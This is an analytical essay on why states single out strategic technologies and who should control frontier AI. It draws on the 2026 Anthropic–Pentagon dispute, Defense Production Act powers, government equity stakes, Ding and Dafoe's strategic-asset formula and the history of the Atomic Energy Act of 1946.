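# Why governments treat powerful technologies as their business, and what that means for who controls AI

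## The actors, the tools of the state, and what civilian-led governance means

Governments have long treated some technologies as their own business, even when private firms invented and sold them. They have funded research, bought the products, restricted exports and occasionally taken over whole industries. Artificial intelligence (AI) now gets the same attention. In the United States, a few private companies build the most capable systems, and armies and intelligence services want them as much as offices and hospitals do. This raises the question of who decides how a military may use a system that a private company built.

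Almost exactly this question came up in early 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, held to two limits on military use (no mass surveillance of Americans, no fully autonomous weapons), and the US Department of Defense objected. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a 2026 essay in the Cairo Review, treats the dispute as one about authority, since both sides agreed that the state should have the technology. Ordinary practice supports both positions. A firm may normally decline a sale or put conditions on it, but an aircraft maker does not normally tell an air force which lawful missions to fly. A legislature, a court or a civilian agency could also set the rules for both, so that neither side decides.

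### State, firms and researchers

Leung (2019) distinguishes three actors in *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, an Oxford doctoral thesis that draws on the American histories of aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography. The state wants economic growth, military strength and protection from the harm a technology can do. Firms want profit, and are interested in military uses to the extent that the military pays. Researchers, meaning those in universities and non-profit institutes, want to pursue their research, whether for prestige, money or knowledge itself.

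Only the state can make law, which binds both firms and researchers. The state and firms both have money for research, and researchers need it, so they have to accept the funder's conditions. Firms are best at turning a finding into a product. Public worry about a technology limits what the state and firms can do, but researchers can often make use of that worry because they loosely represent the public's interest in knowledge.

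This balance shifts as a technology matures. In Leung's account, the state pays for most of the early work, when uncertainty keeps private investors away, and firms take over the funding once there are products to sell. The technology's military value tends to become clear at about the same time. So the state starts to want the technology badly just when its research money gives it less influence, and it has to find other ways to influence development. AI doesn't quite fit the scheme, because many leading researchers now work inside the firms. Their influence comes largely from what they will and won't do as employees.

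A bigger difficulty is that Leung treats the state as one national government. This is a fair simplification for comparing decades of history, but the state's goals mostly belong to different bodies. Commerce and science agencies look after trade, research and technical standards. The US Department of Commerce, for example, houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. The armed forces want the best equipment and the assurance that no supplier can withhold it in a crisis. Intelligence services want to learn other countries' secrets and protect their own, and these goals can conflict within a single agency. The US National Security Agency, as the Cairo Review notes, has both an offensive and a defensive mission, so it has reason both to exploit a flaw in widely used software and to get it fixed. The legislature writes the laws and approves spending, and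 the courts decide whether officials have followed those laws.

Even the courts have disagreed over Anthropic. In August 2026 a California judge found that the Pentagon had engaged in "unlawful retaliation" when it designated the company a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers defence systems (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). In September a federal appeals court upheld the company's exclusion from military contracts (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

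A single decision can also have conflicting aims. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China on security grounds, but it has let the chip designers Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips there in exchange for part of the revenue, according to *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The government therefore earns money from sales that its export officials are supposed to limit. Sometimes nobody has settled which body decides. When the government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 in 2026, cloud companies, AI labs, intelligence agencies and White House officials appear to have "improvised a decision process in real time", according to the Cairo Review.

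### The tools, from lightest to heaviest

State involvement runs from a research grant to outright ownership. In rough order of how far they intrude on a private firm, the main tools are these:

1. Research money lets the state decide which problems people work on.
2. Purchasing lets it decide what a supplier builds for it, on what terms, and which suppliers get no orders.
3. Reporting duties let it decide what a firm must disclose, such as the results of safety tests.
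4. Export controls, which require a government licence before a good, a piece of software or knowledge goes to foreigners, let it decide who abroad may have the technology.
5. Secrecy orders let it decide who may know of an invention, and so whether the inventor may publish it.
6. Compelled supply lets it decide whose order a company fills first.
7. Shareholding lets it vote on company decisions, as far as the terms of the shares allow.
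8. Ownership lets it decide everything that the shareholders and their managers used to decide.

Nationalization, the last of these, means the state takes ownership and control of a company or industry. Soft nationalization means the state gains control over what private companies do with a technology without owning them, usually by combining several of the lighter tools.

Research funding gave the US government considerable influence over the early internet. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, published by the research institute IGCC, Kim (2026) recounts how DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set the research agenda, federal agencies defined the protocols and universities built the technical foundations. Many private firms entered in the 1990s, but they built on this public base, and the government could still exert influence through regulation, standards and purchasing.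 Kim argues that AI broke this arrangement because private labs developed large language models outside any publicly designed framework. The contrast is slightly overstated, since DARPA funded a good deal of AI research from the 1960s on, but the agency had no comparable role in designing the systems that companies now sell.

The main legal basis for compelled supply in the United States is the Defense Production Act. Congress passed it in 1950 for the Korean War, and presidents have since used it for purposes as different as missile production and baby formula deliveries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. The act also supports tools further down the list. In 2023 President Biden used it to require developers of powerful AI models to share their safety-test results with the government.

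The act's first title lets the president require a company to accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must consider this necessary or appropriate for national defence, the material must be scarce, critical and essential to defence, and there must be no other way to meet defence needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. These conditions suit a steel mill better than an AI lab. Scarcity is an odd test for a model, which a company can copy at almost no cost, although the computing power that runs it is scarce.

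The original act also let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, as the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense notes. Since then, the government has been able to use the act to have its orders filled before other customers' orders, but not to take over a factory.

Most of the remaining powers also expire unless Congress renews them, and they lapsed for some weeks in late 2025. In April 2026 a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would let the government compel supply only during a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. The president declares national emergencies, so the limit may be looser than it sounds. The powers were due to expire again on September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included an extension in the text of a stopgap funding bill. According to GovCon Wire's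 *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, the stopgap became law in early September and provides funding until December 11.

Shareholding is the tool whose use has changed most. For decades the US government encouraged industry with grants and tax incentives and generally avoided owning shares, as Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* explains. By July 2026 the Trump administration had made 30 equity or near-equity deals worth about $26.7 billion, according to *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (Roytburg, 2026). Four agencies handle these deals, and no single ledger lists them all. Only one of the four, the Development Finance Corporation, has clear legal authority to own equity.

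The largest holding is 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel, and it gives the government surprisingly few rights. The government has no board seat and no right to information, and it has agreed to vote with the board on most matters. The deal also cancelled the clawback and profit-sharing provisions of an earlier $2.2 billion grant to Intel, so the state moved up the list from grant-giver to shareholder but ended up with fewer conditions than before. In 2023, by contrast, it could demand test results from AI companies in which it held no shares. The tools are ordered by how far the state reaches into private property, which is a poor guide to how much say it gets over any particular use. Even a small holding can carry real power if its terms provide for it. For example, the administration kept a "golden share" in US Steel, a type of share that usually gives its holder a veto over certain major decisions.

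AI companies may themselves invite the state to become a part-owner. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was suggesting that leading AI companies give US sovereign funds 5% of their equity, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). President Trump then told TIME that the government might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an October report, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026). Such stakes would make the government part-owner of companies that it also tests and regulates, and CSIS lists the conflict between the state's roles as investor and regulator among the risks of such deals.

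### What "civilian" can mean

People who want civilians in charge of AI can mean different things. They may mean that elected civilians command the armed forces. The US president and the secretary of defense are both civilians, so by this definition AI policy would be civilian even if the Pentagon ran all of it. They may mean that non-military agencies lead on policy, under laws that a legislature writes and courts apply. Or they may mean that private companies decide, as Anthropic did when it set limits on the use of its models.

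From here on, civilian-led governance means that legislatures, courts and non-military agencies set and enforce the rules. Defence and intelligence bodies can advise on the rules or use the technology, but they do not lead. The term does not mean civilian command here, because almost any arrangement in a democracy would meet that standard. It also does not mean company control, because that leaves out the public bodies whose role is in dispute.

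Even so, it can be hard to tell whether the civilian or the defence side leads. The House bill on the Defense Production Act would require an agency to get the consent of the act's fund manager before guaranteeing a loan. That manager is currently the secretary of defense, so the bill would strengthen the defence side even though it limits the president elsewhere. The Intel shares belong to the Department of Commerce, but roughly a third of them stay in escrow until Intel meets milestones under a Pentagon chip programme.

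### Why one model serves offices, laboratories and armies

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, and a frontier lab is a company that builds such models. Developers train a model on enormous quantities of text, computer code and often images, until it can answer questions and carry out instructions on almost any subject. They do not build it for a single job, so the same model can draft a contract, plan a laboratory experiment or summarise intelligence reports for a general's staff, depending on the user's instructions.

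Frontier AI is both a dual-use technology, meaning it has civilian and military uses, and a general purpose technology, meaning people use it across most of the economy and it keeps improving. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (2024) likens it to electricity rather than to a specific tool or weapon. Dafoe (2022) offers three views of AI, as a general purpose technology, an information technology and an intelligence technology. The last probably best explains why one model has so many kinds of customer, because nearly all skilled work, including soldiering, involves reading, reasoning and planning.

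With many older dual-use goods, an official could tell the military version from the civilian one by looking at it. A tank and a tractor may come out of the same factory, but they are easy to tell apart. An AI model may have no such visible difference. Anthropic's Mythos model was so good at finding security flaws that the company kept it from general release and gave it to selected companies and organizations responsible for critical software. An engineer who wants to repair a flaw and a spy who wants to exploit it would ask such a model for much the same thing. Control therefore has to depend on who gets access, for what purpose, and who checks how the model is used.

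An AI lab that runs its own model has far more control over how customers use it than a power company has over how customers use electricity. The lab can monitor use and train the model to decline certain requests, while a power company can't see what its customers do with the current or block particular uses. The lab loses most of this control if it publishes the trained model for anyone to download and run.

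### The kinds of evidence

Leung calls AI a strategic general purpose technology, meaning one that could create vast economic value and substantially affect national security. Theory has to explain why a state would single out such a technology as a strategic asset, one that firms and individual agencies would handle badly for the nation if left alone. An observer can use a good theory to decide what to look for, but it can't establish that officials reason as the theory describes. Historical cases show what governments did with atomic energy, cryptography, satellites and chips, and how it turned out, though none matches AI closely.

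Official documents and budgets are good evidence of what agencies want and will pay for, but weaker evidence of what they do, since much of that is secret. The episodes of 2026 show parts of the state disagreeing with each other, but the record is fresh and AI companies are parties to several of the disputes, so both the companies' accounts and the government's need attribution. Comparison with China, Britain and the European Union helps to separate what most states would do from what American institutions produce. Forecasts can be the strictest test if they were made early enough to be wrong. In 2019 Leung predicted that the US government would tighten its hold on AI through tools such as export controls, that AI firms would come under more pressure to serve national defence, and that researchers would lose influence.

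## Theories of why states single out some technologies

Importance alone can't explain why a government singles out a technology, so a theory has to identify what else matters. Every country needs wheat and every army needs machine guns, but heads of government rarely have to think about either, because there are plenty of suppliers and the usual buyers manage well enough.

*The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) is the most systematic attempt to explain why states single out some technologies. Scholars had argued since the 1950s over which goods count as "strategic". Some looked for military usefulness, some for the lack of a substitute, and some for industries whose early leaders are hard to catch or whose benefits spread widely. Ding and Dafoe bring these ideas together by asking where firms and individual armed services, acting in their own interests, will fall short of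 what the nation needs to compete with other states.

### Importance, externality and rivalry

They express the answer as a product:

strategic level = importance × externality × rivalry

Ding and Dafoe call the last factor "nationalization", by which they mean how rivalrous the externality is between nations, or how much more it helps or harms one nation than its competitors. "Rivalry" is a clearer name, because "nationalization" usually means that the state takes over an industry.

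Importance is an asset's usefulness to the economy or the military. Freight transport, for example, contributes more to growth than high-end fashion does. An externality is a benefit or harm to people other than those who decide on the activity that causes it. A company that pays for basic research does less of it than would be best for the country, because competitors learn from the results and gain some of the benefit. Military organizations have the same problem. A navy has little reason to spend its own budget on a system that would mainly help the air force.

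Rivalry is high when the benefit stays within a country or among its allies, as with a national rail network, and low when it soon reaches everyone, as with most advances in medicine. Rivalry can also be low for harms. If a natural disaster cut off the oil supply of two warring countries and hurt both about equally, neither would gain an advantage over the other.

Because the factors multiply, a very low score on one of them keeps the whole result low, so an important weapon can fail to be strategic. Infantry platoons can't do without the M240 machine gun, but most nations can easily build or buy such a weapon, so there is hardly any externality for a government to correct. Even nuclear weapons may score low, because a state that controls its whole arsenal may already have taken every externality into account. The formula therefore measures how much attention an asset still needs, which can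 differ a lot from how much power it gives. Oddly, this means that successful state control should lower an asset's score.

### Three kinds of externality

Ding and Dafoe describe three "logics" by which an externality can arise. Under the cumulative logic, early success makes later success easier, so latecomers face high barriers. Their main example is aircraft engines since 1945. Engine makers need expensive research and long practice, and Chinese defence firms still trailed the leaders in 2021 despite government support. Private investors may not wait that long for a return. Much of the knowledge behind stealth fighters lies in how whole organizations work, so a rival can't get it by stealing blueprints or kidnapping engineers. Such leads tend to fade once production methods become standard, as happened with steel.

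The infrastructure logic applies to technologies whose benefits spread across the economy or the armed forces. American railways between 1850 and 1890 let workers move, let manufacturers produce on a larger scale and carried perishable food to new markets. No railway company could charge for all these benefits, so companies left to themselves would build less than the country could use. Radar shows the same problem inside a military. Germany had an early lead over Britain, but its navy, which began work on radar in the early 1930s, shared nothing with the air force. When British bombers raided Germany two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected them, but no fighters took off. Britain had less advanced radar but quickly built it into a working air defence system.

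The dependency logic concerns supplies that someone could cut off and that have few substitutes. Germany needed nitrates for explosives in the First World War, but Chile produced almost 80% of the world's supply, and the British naval blockade stopped the imports. Germany might have lost much earlier if it had not developed synthetic nitrogen. A peacetime importer looking for cheap nitrate had no reason to consider the risk of national defeat.

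Governments can also worry about depending on a domestic supplier. In November 1988 the American company Avtex announced that it was closing, which alarmed the US military because nobody else made a rayon fibre that missiles and rockets required. Approving a substitute would have taken longer than the existing stock would last, so officials and aerospace firms negotiated a deal to keep the company open.

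Several logics can apply at once, as all three do to oil and computer chips. They can also conflict. When Winston Churchill considered converting the British navy from coal to oil, he could expect faster ships with a longer range, but Britain had plenty of coal and would have to import oil from distant countries.

### A worked example

The scores in the following table, on a scale from 0 to 1, are invented and only illustrate how the multiplication works. Model weights are the numbers a developer sets during training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model.

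| Asset (all scores invented) | Importance | Externality | Rivalry | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle ammunition | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.06 |
| Basic medical research | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Leading-edge AI chips | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| Frontier model weights, if rivals are years behind | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| Frontier model weights, if rivals are months behind | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.13 |

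An army is helpless without ammunition, but many factories make it and the army can order more by itself, so the externality is low and the product is only 0.06. Medical research has a large externality, but other countries soon share the benefit. A simple average would give medical research 0.63, not far below the 0.80 for the weights of a model that rivals can't match, while multiplication gives it about a sixth of the weights' score.

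The externality for model weights comes mainly from theft. A lab that loses its weights to a foreign spy loses some business, but its country may lose much more, so the lab will probably spend too little on security. That underspending matters less if foreign developers can match each new model within months, whether by copying it or by their own work. The model is still as useful, but it gives its home country much less of a lead, so the score falls from 0.50 to 0.13. A government that reasoned this way would worry less about guarding each model and more about the chips, which every country still needs to run its models.

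In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which was roughly competitive with OpenAI's technology, according to *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), a Phenomenal World essay on US technology policy. A US House committee concluded that DeepSeek had evaded American restrictions by buying Nvidia chips through intermediaries in Singapore. If the committee was right, the episode is evidence that models spread and that the chips were worth some trouble to get.

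The result also depends on which externality goes into the formula. If the worry is that a hostile state will use a copied model to attack power stations, then fast spread abroad is itself the harm, and rivalry might stay high. Officials would have to score each externality separately, and two careful officials could still disagree about the scores, but the formula would help them see more clearly what they disagree about.

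### How Ding and Dafoe apply the scheme to AI

Ding and Dafoe think all three logics apply to AI, but that the infrastructure logic matters most. As a general purpose technology, AI could improve many industries over a long period, and private investors would capture only part of the gain. They cite a study of six earlier general purpose technologies, which found that large and lasting government investment was necessary to speed up their commercial development.

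This argument is now weaker for frontier models, which do not seem to lack private money. Phenomenal World reports that four American companies were spending a combined $320 billion in 2025, much of it on data centres and other AI infrastructure. The argument works better for things those companies have less reason to pay for, such as helping other industries use the technology.

Ding and Dafoe expect reorganization to be the hard part for the armed forces. They point to the Pentagon's trouble with ordinary software in the 1980s, when its weapons systems used about 400 programming languages and variants and the services fought attempts to impose a standard. They think the same could happen with AI, which is also software.

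How strongly the cumulative logic applies varies more from one use of AI to the next. Large internet platforms seem to benefit from a feedback loop in which more users bring more data, the data improves the models, and better models attract more users. A military lead in image recognition may not last, because much of the research is open and civilian. A lead in weapons that combine AI with other complex systems could be much harder for a rival to close.

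They thought dependency got more than its share of attention, mostly because of chips. Chipmaking equipment shows how the logics can conflict. US firms had around half of the world market. Export controls would let Washington use China's dependence against it, but they would also shift sales to European and Japanese competitors, and in this industry sales pay for the next generation of machines. The formula can't determine which consideration should take priority.

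It also leaves open how broadly to define an "asset". A 1986 report by the US Department of Commerce found that the country had a trade deficit in high-tech industries, but the category included makers of scales and cash registers. When analysts counted high-tech products instead, a deficit of $17 billion for 1985–1988 became a surplus of $3.5 billion. An official who scores "AI" as a single asset could make the same mistake of using too broad a category. A high score also does not justify intervention by itself. Ding and Dafoe warn that wasteful projects and lobbying for subsidies could cost more than the market failure.

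### A life cycle of help and conflict

The formula applies to a technology at one moment. Leung instead follows a strategic general purpose technology over its lifetime, in terms of the three actors introduced earlier: the state, firms and researchers.

In her first phase, emergence and promise, several discoveries combine to open a new field, mostly with public money. The second phase, commercialization and proliferation, starts when private capital arrives. Costs fall, markets become global and researchers form an international community. Successful use in combat often draws military attention, other states build their own capabilities, and the country that started ahead loses some of its lead. In the third phase, consolidation and contestation, a few large firms come to dominate and their conflicts with the state grow. This phase often starts with an accident or a case of misuse that frightens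 the public and makes new regulation possible.

Leung expects each pair of actors to help each other in some ways and collide in others:

| Pair | How they help each other | Where they collide |
|---|---|---|
| State and firms | Firms supply technology that the state can't build itself (grows over time) | The state tries to stop firms from spreading the technology abroad; the public criticizes firms that sell to the military (both grow) |
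| State and researchers | The state pays for research (fades) | The state tries to stop researchers from spreading knowledge and talent abroad (grows) |
| Firms and researchers | Firms pay for research (grows) | Researchers object to the ethical and social consequences of what firms do (grows) |

The model thus explains how the state can become a firm's eager customer while regulating it more strictly. The state increasingly wants the product, and for the same reason it wants to keep others from getting it.

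Leung checked this against her cases from aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography. In all of them, private funding grew relative to public funding, the state came to depend on commercial technology, and it tried harder to stop that technology from spreading. The parts about conscience and public opinion fit fewer cases, since public anger at firms that sold to the state appeared only in cryptography, and ethical clashes between researchers and firms appeared only in biotechnology.

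She concluded that the model had left out some circumstances. It matters whether a technology began as a defence project or a civilian one, whether firms deal with consumers who might object to military work, and whether the industry could survive without government orders. Rocket companies mostly could not, which gave the state a strong hold over them. A frontier lab with millions of civilian customers is better placed to refuse the state.

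The model fits the three cases well overall, but Leung refined it partly in response to them, so they are not an independent test. All three are also American, so a pattern they share could come from American institutions as much as from the technologies.

### The security dilemma

Leung's model is mostly about politics within one country. Another explanation starts from governments' fear of each other. Suppose one state builds AI systems for its own defence. Its neighbour can't be sure that the systems are, or will remain, defensive, so it builds similar ones as a precaution. The first state takes this as evidence that it was right to worry and builds more. Both may end up poorer and no safer, although neither wanted a contest. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950.

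Robert Jervis, another political scientist, argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when outsiders can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI meets at least the second condition. A model that finds software flaws is useful to both defenders and attackers, so a government would learn little about a rival's intentions from seeing that the rival had one. Leung similarly argues that a state can see its own military build-up as just an ordinary use of a valuable technology while another state sees it as malicious.

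This complicates the Ding and Dafoe formula, because rivalry then depends on what governments believe as well as on the technology itself. If two governments each believe that AI will decide who is stronger, each has a reason to restrict the other's access, and AI then becomes a real source of advantage and loss. This could happen even if the original belief was exaggerated.

Relations between the United States and China fit the pattern fairly well. In May 2015 the Chinese government issued "Made in China 2025", a plan to develop ten strategic industries. In March 2018, in an early step in the trade war, the US trade representative published a report on Chinese trade practices that mentioned the plan 116 times, according to Ding and Dafoe. The United States restricted China's access to advanced chips in 2022, and Chinese companies increased their own chip research and production. According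 to Phenomenal World, the restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. In October 2025 China announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths and other critical minerals.

Still, a sequence like this doesn't show that each step caused the next. China was already pursuing its own strategic industries in 2015, well before the chip controls, so it might have built up its chip industry anyway.

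### Spreading a technology or inventing it

In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding argues that governments often focus too much on leading in invention and dominating the newest industries. He thinks a country gains more in the long run by spreading a general purpose technology through its whole economy faster than its rivals, even if someone else invented it.

Britain's industrial rise is one of Ding's main examples. In the ChinaTalk interview *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, he says that the slow spread of iron machinery and mechanization through the entire economy drove this rise, though people tend to notice the fast-growing cotton industry. The United States later overtook Britain with the help of machine tools, although Germany had the more brilliant chemists. In the 1980s Japanese firms led in consumer electronics, but computers spread more widely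 through American businesses.

These technologies take a long time to spread because users have to change how they work. Electrification is the standard example. *Engines of Power* (2021) recounts that factories saw most of the productivity gains only after they gave each machine its own electric motor. A country therefore needs many competent engineers as well as a few outstanding scientists. Ding judges that the United States is better placed than China to train such people for AI.

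If Ding is right, secrecy and export controls are of limited use. They may slow a rival's access to a new model, but they do nothing to help a hospital or a factory at home use it well. They could be harmful if they also made access harder for domestic businesses. Ding's view builds on the infrastructure logic of his earlier work with Dafoe but gives much less weight to guarding a lead.

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a review of Ding's book by political scientists, finds his history largely persuasive and his guidance for policymakers less so. Drezner objects that people recognize a general purpose technology only in hindsight. If green energy turned out to matter more than AI, a country might need quite different institutions to spread it. He adds that the benefits take decades to arrive, longer than most politicians can wait,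 and that the theory leaves out politics even though every new technology creates winners and losers.

Wei and Solingen point out that governments sometimes deliberately block the spread of a technology, and cite the Trump administration's efforts against renewable energy. They also ask whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it can replace workers quickly and so speed its own spread. This may be the most important question for Ding's argument. Electric motors needed people to redesign factories around them. If AI systems can do much of the equivalent work themselves, a country needs fewer trained engineers, and a lead in the best models could turn into economic strength much faster than a lead in electricity did.

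### "Strategic" as a way to win money and favours

A more suspicious explanation is that people call a technology strategic because they benefit from the label. An agency may get a bigger budget, and a company may get subsidies or lighter regulation. AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024), a collection of essays critical of large technology companies, gives several versions of this argument. Amba Kak, a contributor, writes that public debate increasingly presents big technology firms as security assets that the state should support rather than restrict with rules.

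The historian Susannah Glickman supplies the best evidence in the collection. When American chipmakers lost sales to Japan in the 1980s, their lobbyists presented the loss as a danger to national security. Government officials did something similar. After Japan announced an ambitious programme in AI and advanced computing, Robert Cooper, the head of DARPA, visited with colleagues, and they came back convinced that Japan was far behind and on the wrong track. Cooper still used the Japanese threat to win support in Congress for a large computing programme. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he admitted later. Congress approved the money in 1983.

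This evidence is unusually strong because it includes what the officials believed in private. But it doesn't show that everyone was pretending, since Glickman also reports that some people in computing sincerely considered foreign competition their biggest threat. The claim could also be true even if it was useful to the people making it.

The argument over Nvidia's sales to China in 2025 is harder to interpret, because both sides appealed to the national interest and Nvidia's version also matched its commercial interest. Phenomenal World reports that in March no major technology company dared to suggest that China should have access to leading American AI hardware. A few months later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, personally persuaded President Trump to lift a ban on one of the company's chips by arguing that America was better off if China depended on American designs. Security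 experts and former officials called the decision a strategic mistake.

Ding and Dafoe's logics can make sense of both selling chips to China and banning the sales, even if the arguments look like rhetoric. Sales bring revenue for research and keep the buyer dependent, while a ban denies the buyer something it needs. Beijing seems to have taken the dependence seriously. Its officials directed Chinese developers away from the chips after the US commerce secretary spoke of getting them "addicted" to American technology.

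### What would tell the explanations apart

These theories are partly advice about what states should do, and only partly predictions of what they will do. Ding and Dafoe set out when leaders *should* call an asset strategic, and compare their work to a diagnostic tool. They make one causal claim, that states which identify strategic assets well will tend to gain more wealth and power. But they accept that nobody can test it fully, because so much else affects a country's fortunes. Ding's later argument is also largely advice. The AI Now Institute wants governments to judge AI spending by its public benefit. Leung's model is closer to a forecast. The security dilemma predicts how states will react, but not which technology will prompt the reaction.

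If officials respond to externalities, we should expect them to protect neglected goods that nobody lobbies for. We should expect the best-organized industries to get the label, whether or not they need it, if it mainly serves agencies and firms. The Avtex case fits neither expectation neatly, because the fibre was vital but the government noticed only when the factory was about to close.

Machine tools are a better test. In 1986 the United States declared the whole industry strategic and negotiated limits on imports from Japan and other countries, even though several countries made the standard models. Ding and Dafoe consider this a mistake. Lobbying doesn't explain the decision well either, since the American industry consisted of many scattered firms that were poorly placed to organize. The most likely explanation is that officials were sincerely worried about defence and drew the category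 too broadly.

Private records are another way to check for rhetoric, as Cooper's admission shows. A company's reaction to the burdens that come with the label is also evidence. A lab that asks for public money as a national asset but resists any duty to protect its weights is probably using the label as a sales pitch. The claim is more believable from a lab that accepts costly security rules or gives up foreign sales.

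The timing of state controls could distinguish the security dilemma from Leung's model. Suppose China and the United States agreed to limits on military AI and could verify each other's compliance. If fear of China drives American policy, controls on American labs should then loosen. Under Leung's model, pressure on the labs would continue, because the technology would still be spreading and the state would still depend on private firms for it.

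Ding's claim will take the longest to test. It would gain support if a country with second-best models used them more widely than its rivals and then grew faster for many years. It would be in doubt if the country with the best models pulled ahead even though its businesses were slow to adopt them. Governments already show which outcome they expect by how much they spend on the frontier and how much they spend on teaching people to use existing technology.

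## Atomic energy: a state monopoly placed under a civilian commission

The United States government has probably never owned a technology as completely as it owned atomic energy after the Second World War. From 1947 a single federal agency held nearly every plant that could make bomb material, all of the material, and the power to decide who could know how the technology worked. Five civilians ran the agency, and its most important customer was the military. The case helps explain what makes it possible for a state to take over a whole field, and how much civilian control means when a technology's main use is military.

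### The Manhattan Project

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build an atomic bomb. At its peak, about 130,000 people worked on it, and its plant and payroll were comparable to those of the American car industry, according to a short history by the U.S. Department of Energy. By mid-1944 it was spending $100 million a month. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) puts the total cost at $1.889 billion, or about $48 billion in 2011 dollars.

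The government paid for the work and owned the results, but private companies did much of the building. Tennessee Eastman and Union Carbide worked on the uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. The chemical company DuPont built the reactors at Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium. When the first reactor started up in September 1944, its power began to fall after a few hours, and by the next evening it had stopped. Xenon, a by-product of the reaction, was absorbing the neutrons that kept it going. DuPont's engineers had put in many more fuel tubes than the design seemed to need, which some scientists had complained was too cautious. The extra tubes gave the reactor enough power to overcome the problem. Even with unlimited priority and a wartime budget, the state depended on a private firm's engineering judgement.

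It also depended on scientists who could refuse to come. The army planned to run the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, as a military post with the scientists in uniform. The laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, was trying to recruit two physicists who objected that a chain of command was unsuited to research. General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, then promised that the laboratory would stay civilian through 1943. One of the two physicists, Robert Bacher, joined on the condition that he would resign as soon as the laboratory became military, which it never did.

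Three circumstances made state ownership of the whole field possible. The government was the only buyer, since nobody else had a use for an atomic bomb. The material was scarce, and Groves worked secretly to buy up the world's supply. In December 1945 he claimed that a purchasing trust controlled 97% of world uranium output. Finally, there was no civilian market, because atomic power stations were still an idea. The state could therefore forbid private ownership without closing an industry or angering millions of customers.

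### The fight over who would run it

In July 1945, before the public knew the bomb existed, a government committee drafted a law for the peacetime atomic programme. The army helped draft it, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, a note begun by the historian Alex Wellerstein. The draft proposed a nine-member commission with a strong military presence and sweeping powers over research. It reached Congress as the May-Johnson bill, and on October 3 President Truman asked Congress to pass it quickly.

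Groves testified for the bill, as did Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had led the government's wartime science. Oppenheimer accepted it with some misgivings. Many scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge objected because they had put up with military control during the war and saw no reason for it in peacetime. They particularly disliked the penalties for security breaches, which went up to ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine.

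The scientists had almost no political experience, but their lobbying was unusually effective. According to the American Physical Society, scientists at the project's four main sites agreed to send representatives to Washington to meet senators three times a week. About thirty scientists made the trip that autumn. Truman withdrew his support for the bill before the end of November, and on December 20 Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut introduced a rival bill that kept the military out of the commission.

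Groves opposed McMahon's bill because he thought its security rules were weak and because it put the bombs themselves in civilian hands. In February 1946 newspapers reported that Soviet spies had been operating in Canada and the United States. Zaidi and Dafoe note that Groves himself may have been the reporters' confidential source, though other historians suspect the FBI. Public opinion then swung towards a strong military role, and Truman declined for a time to back civilian control.

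The compromise came from Senator Arthur Vandenberg, who had earlier held up the May-Johnson bill. Groves persuaded him to propose attaching a military liaison board to the commission, according to the Nuclear Museum. McMahon's bill, which included a version of that proposal, passed the Senate on June 1 and the House on July 20, and Truman signed it on August 1, 1946.

The scientists won the argument about who would sit on the commission but did badly on secrecy. They had objected to the May-Johnson bill's maximum sentence of ten years in prison. The law that replaced the bill allowed the death penalty for passing on atomic secrets with intent to injure the United States, if a jury recommended it.

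### What the act did

The opening section of the U.S. Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* directed atomic energy toward public welfare and world peace, subject to the "paramount objective" of defence and security. The rest of the act also combined peaceful and military aims.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission, with five full-time members whom the president appointed and the Senate confirmed. The commission became the sole owner of all plants for making fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, except for research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. No private person could own any fissile material. The commission could distribute it for research or medicine, but only in amounts too small for a weapon, and could take it back. Companies could still run the commission's plants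 under contract, as they had during the war. They could not patent an invention useful only for making fissile material or weapons, and anyone who made one had to report it.

The act's treatment of information was even more unusual. It defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power. These data were secret from the start, unless the commission decided that they were safe to publish. Ordinary information becomes classified only when an official decides that it should be secret. Under the act, secrecy depended on the subject, so a physicist working alone might in principle have created a secret, which is why people later called such information "born secret". According to the Federation of American Scientists, the 1946 act and its 1954 successor are the only US statutes that have set up a programme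 to restrict information.

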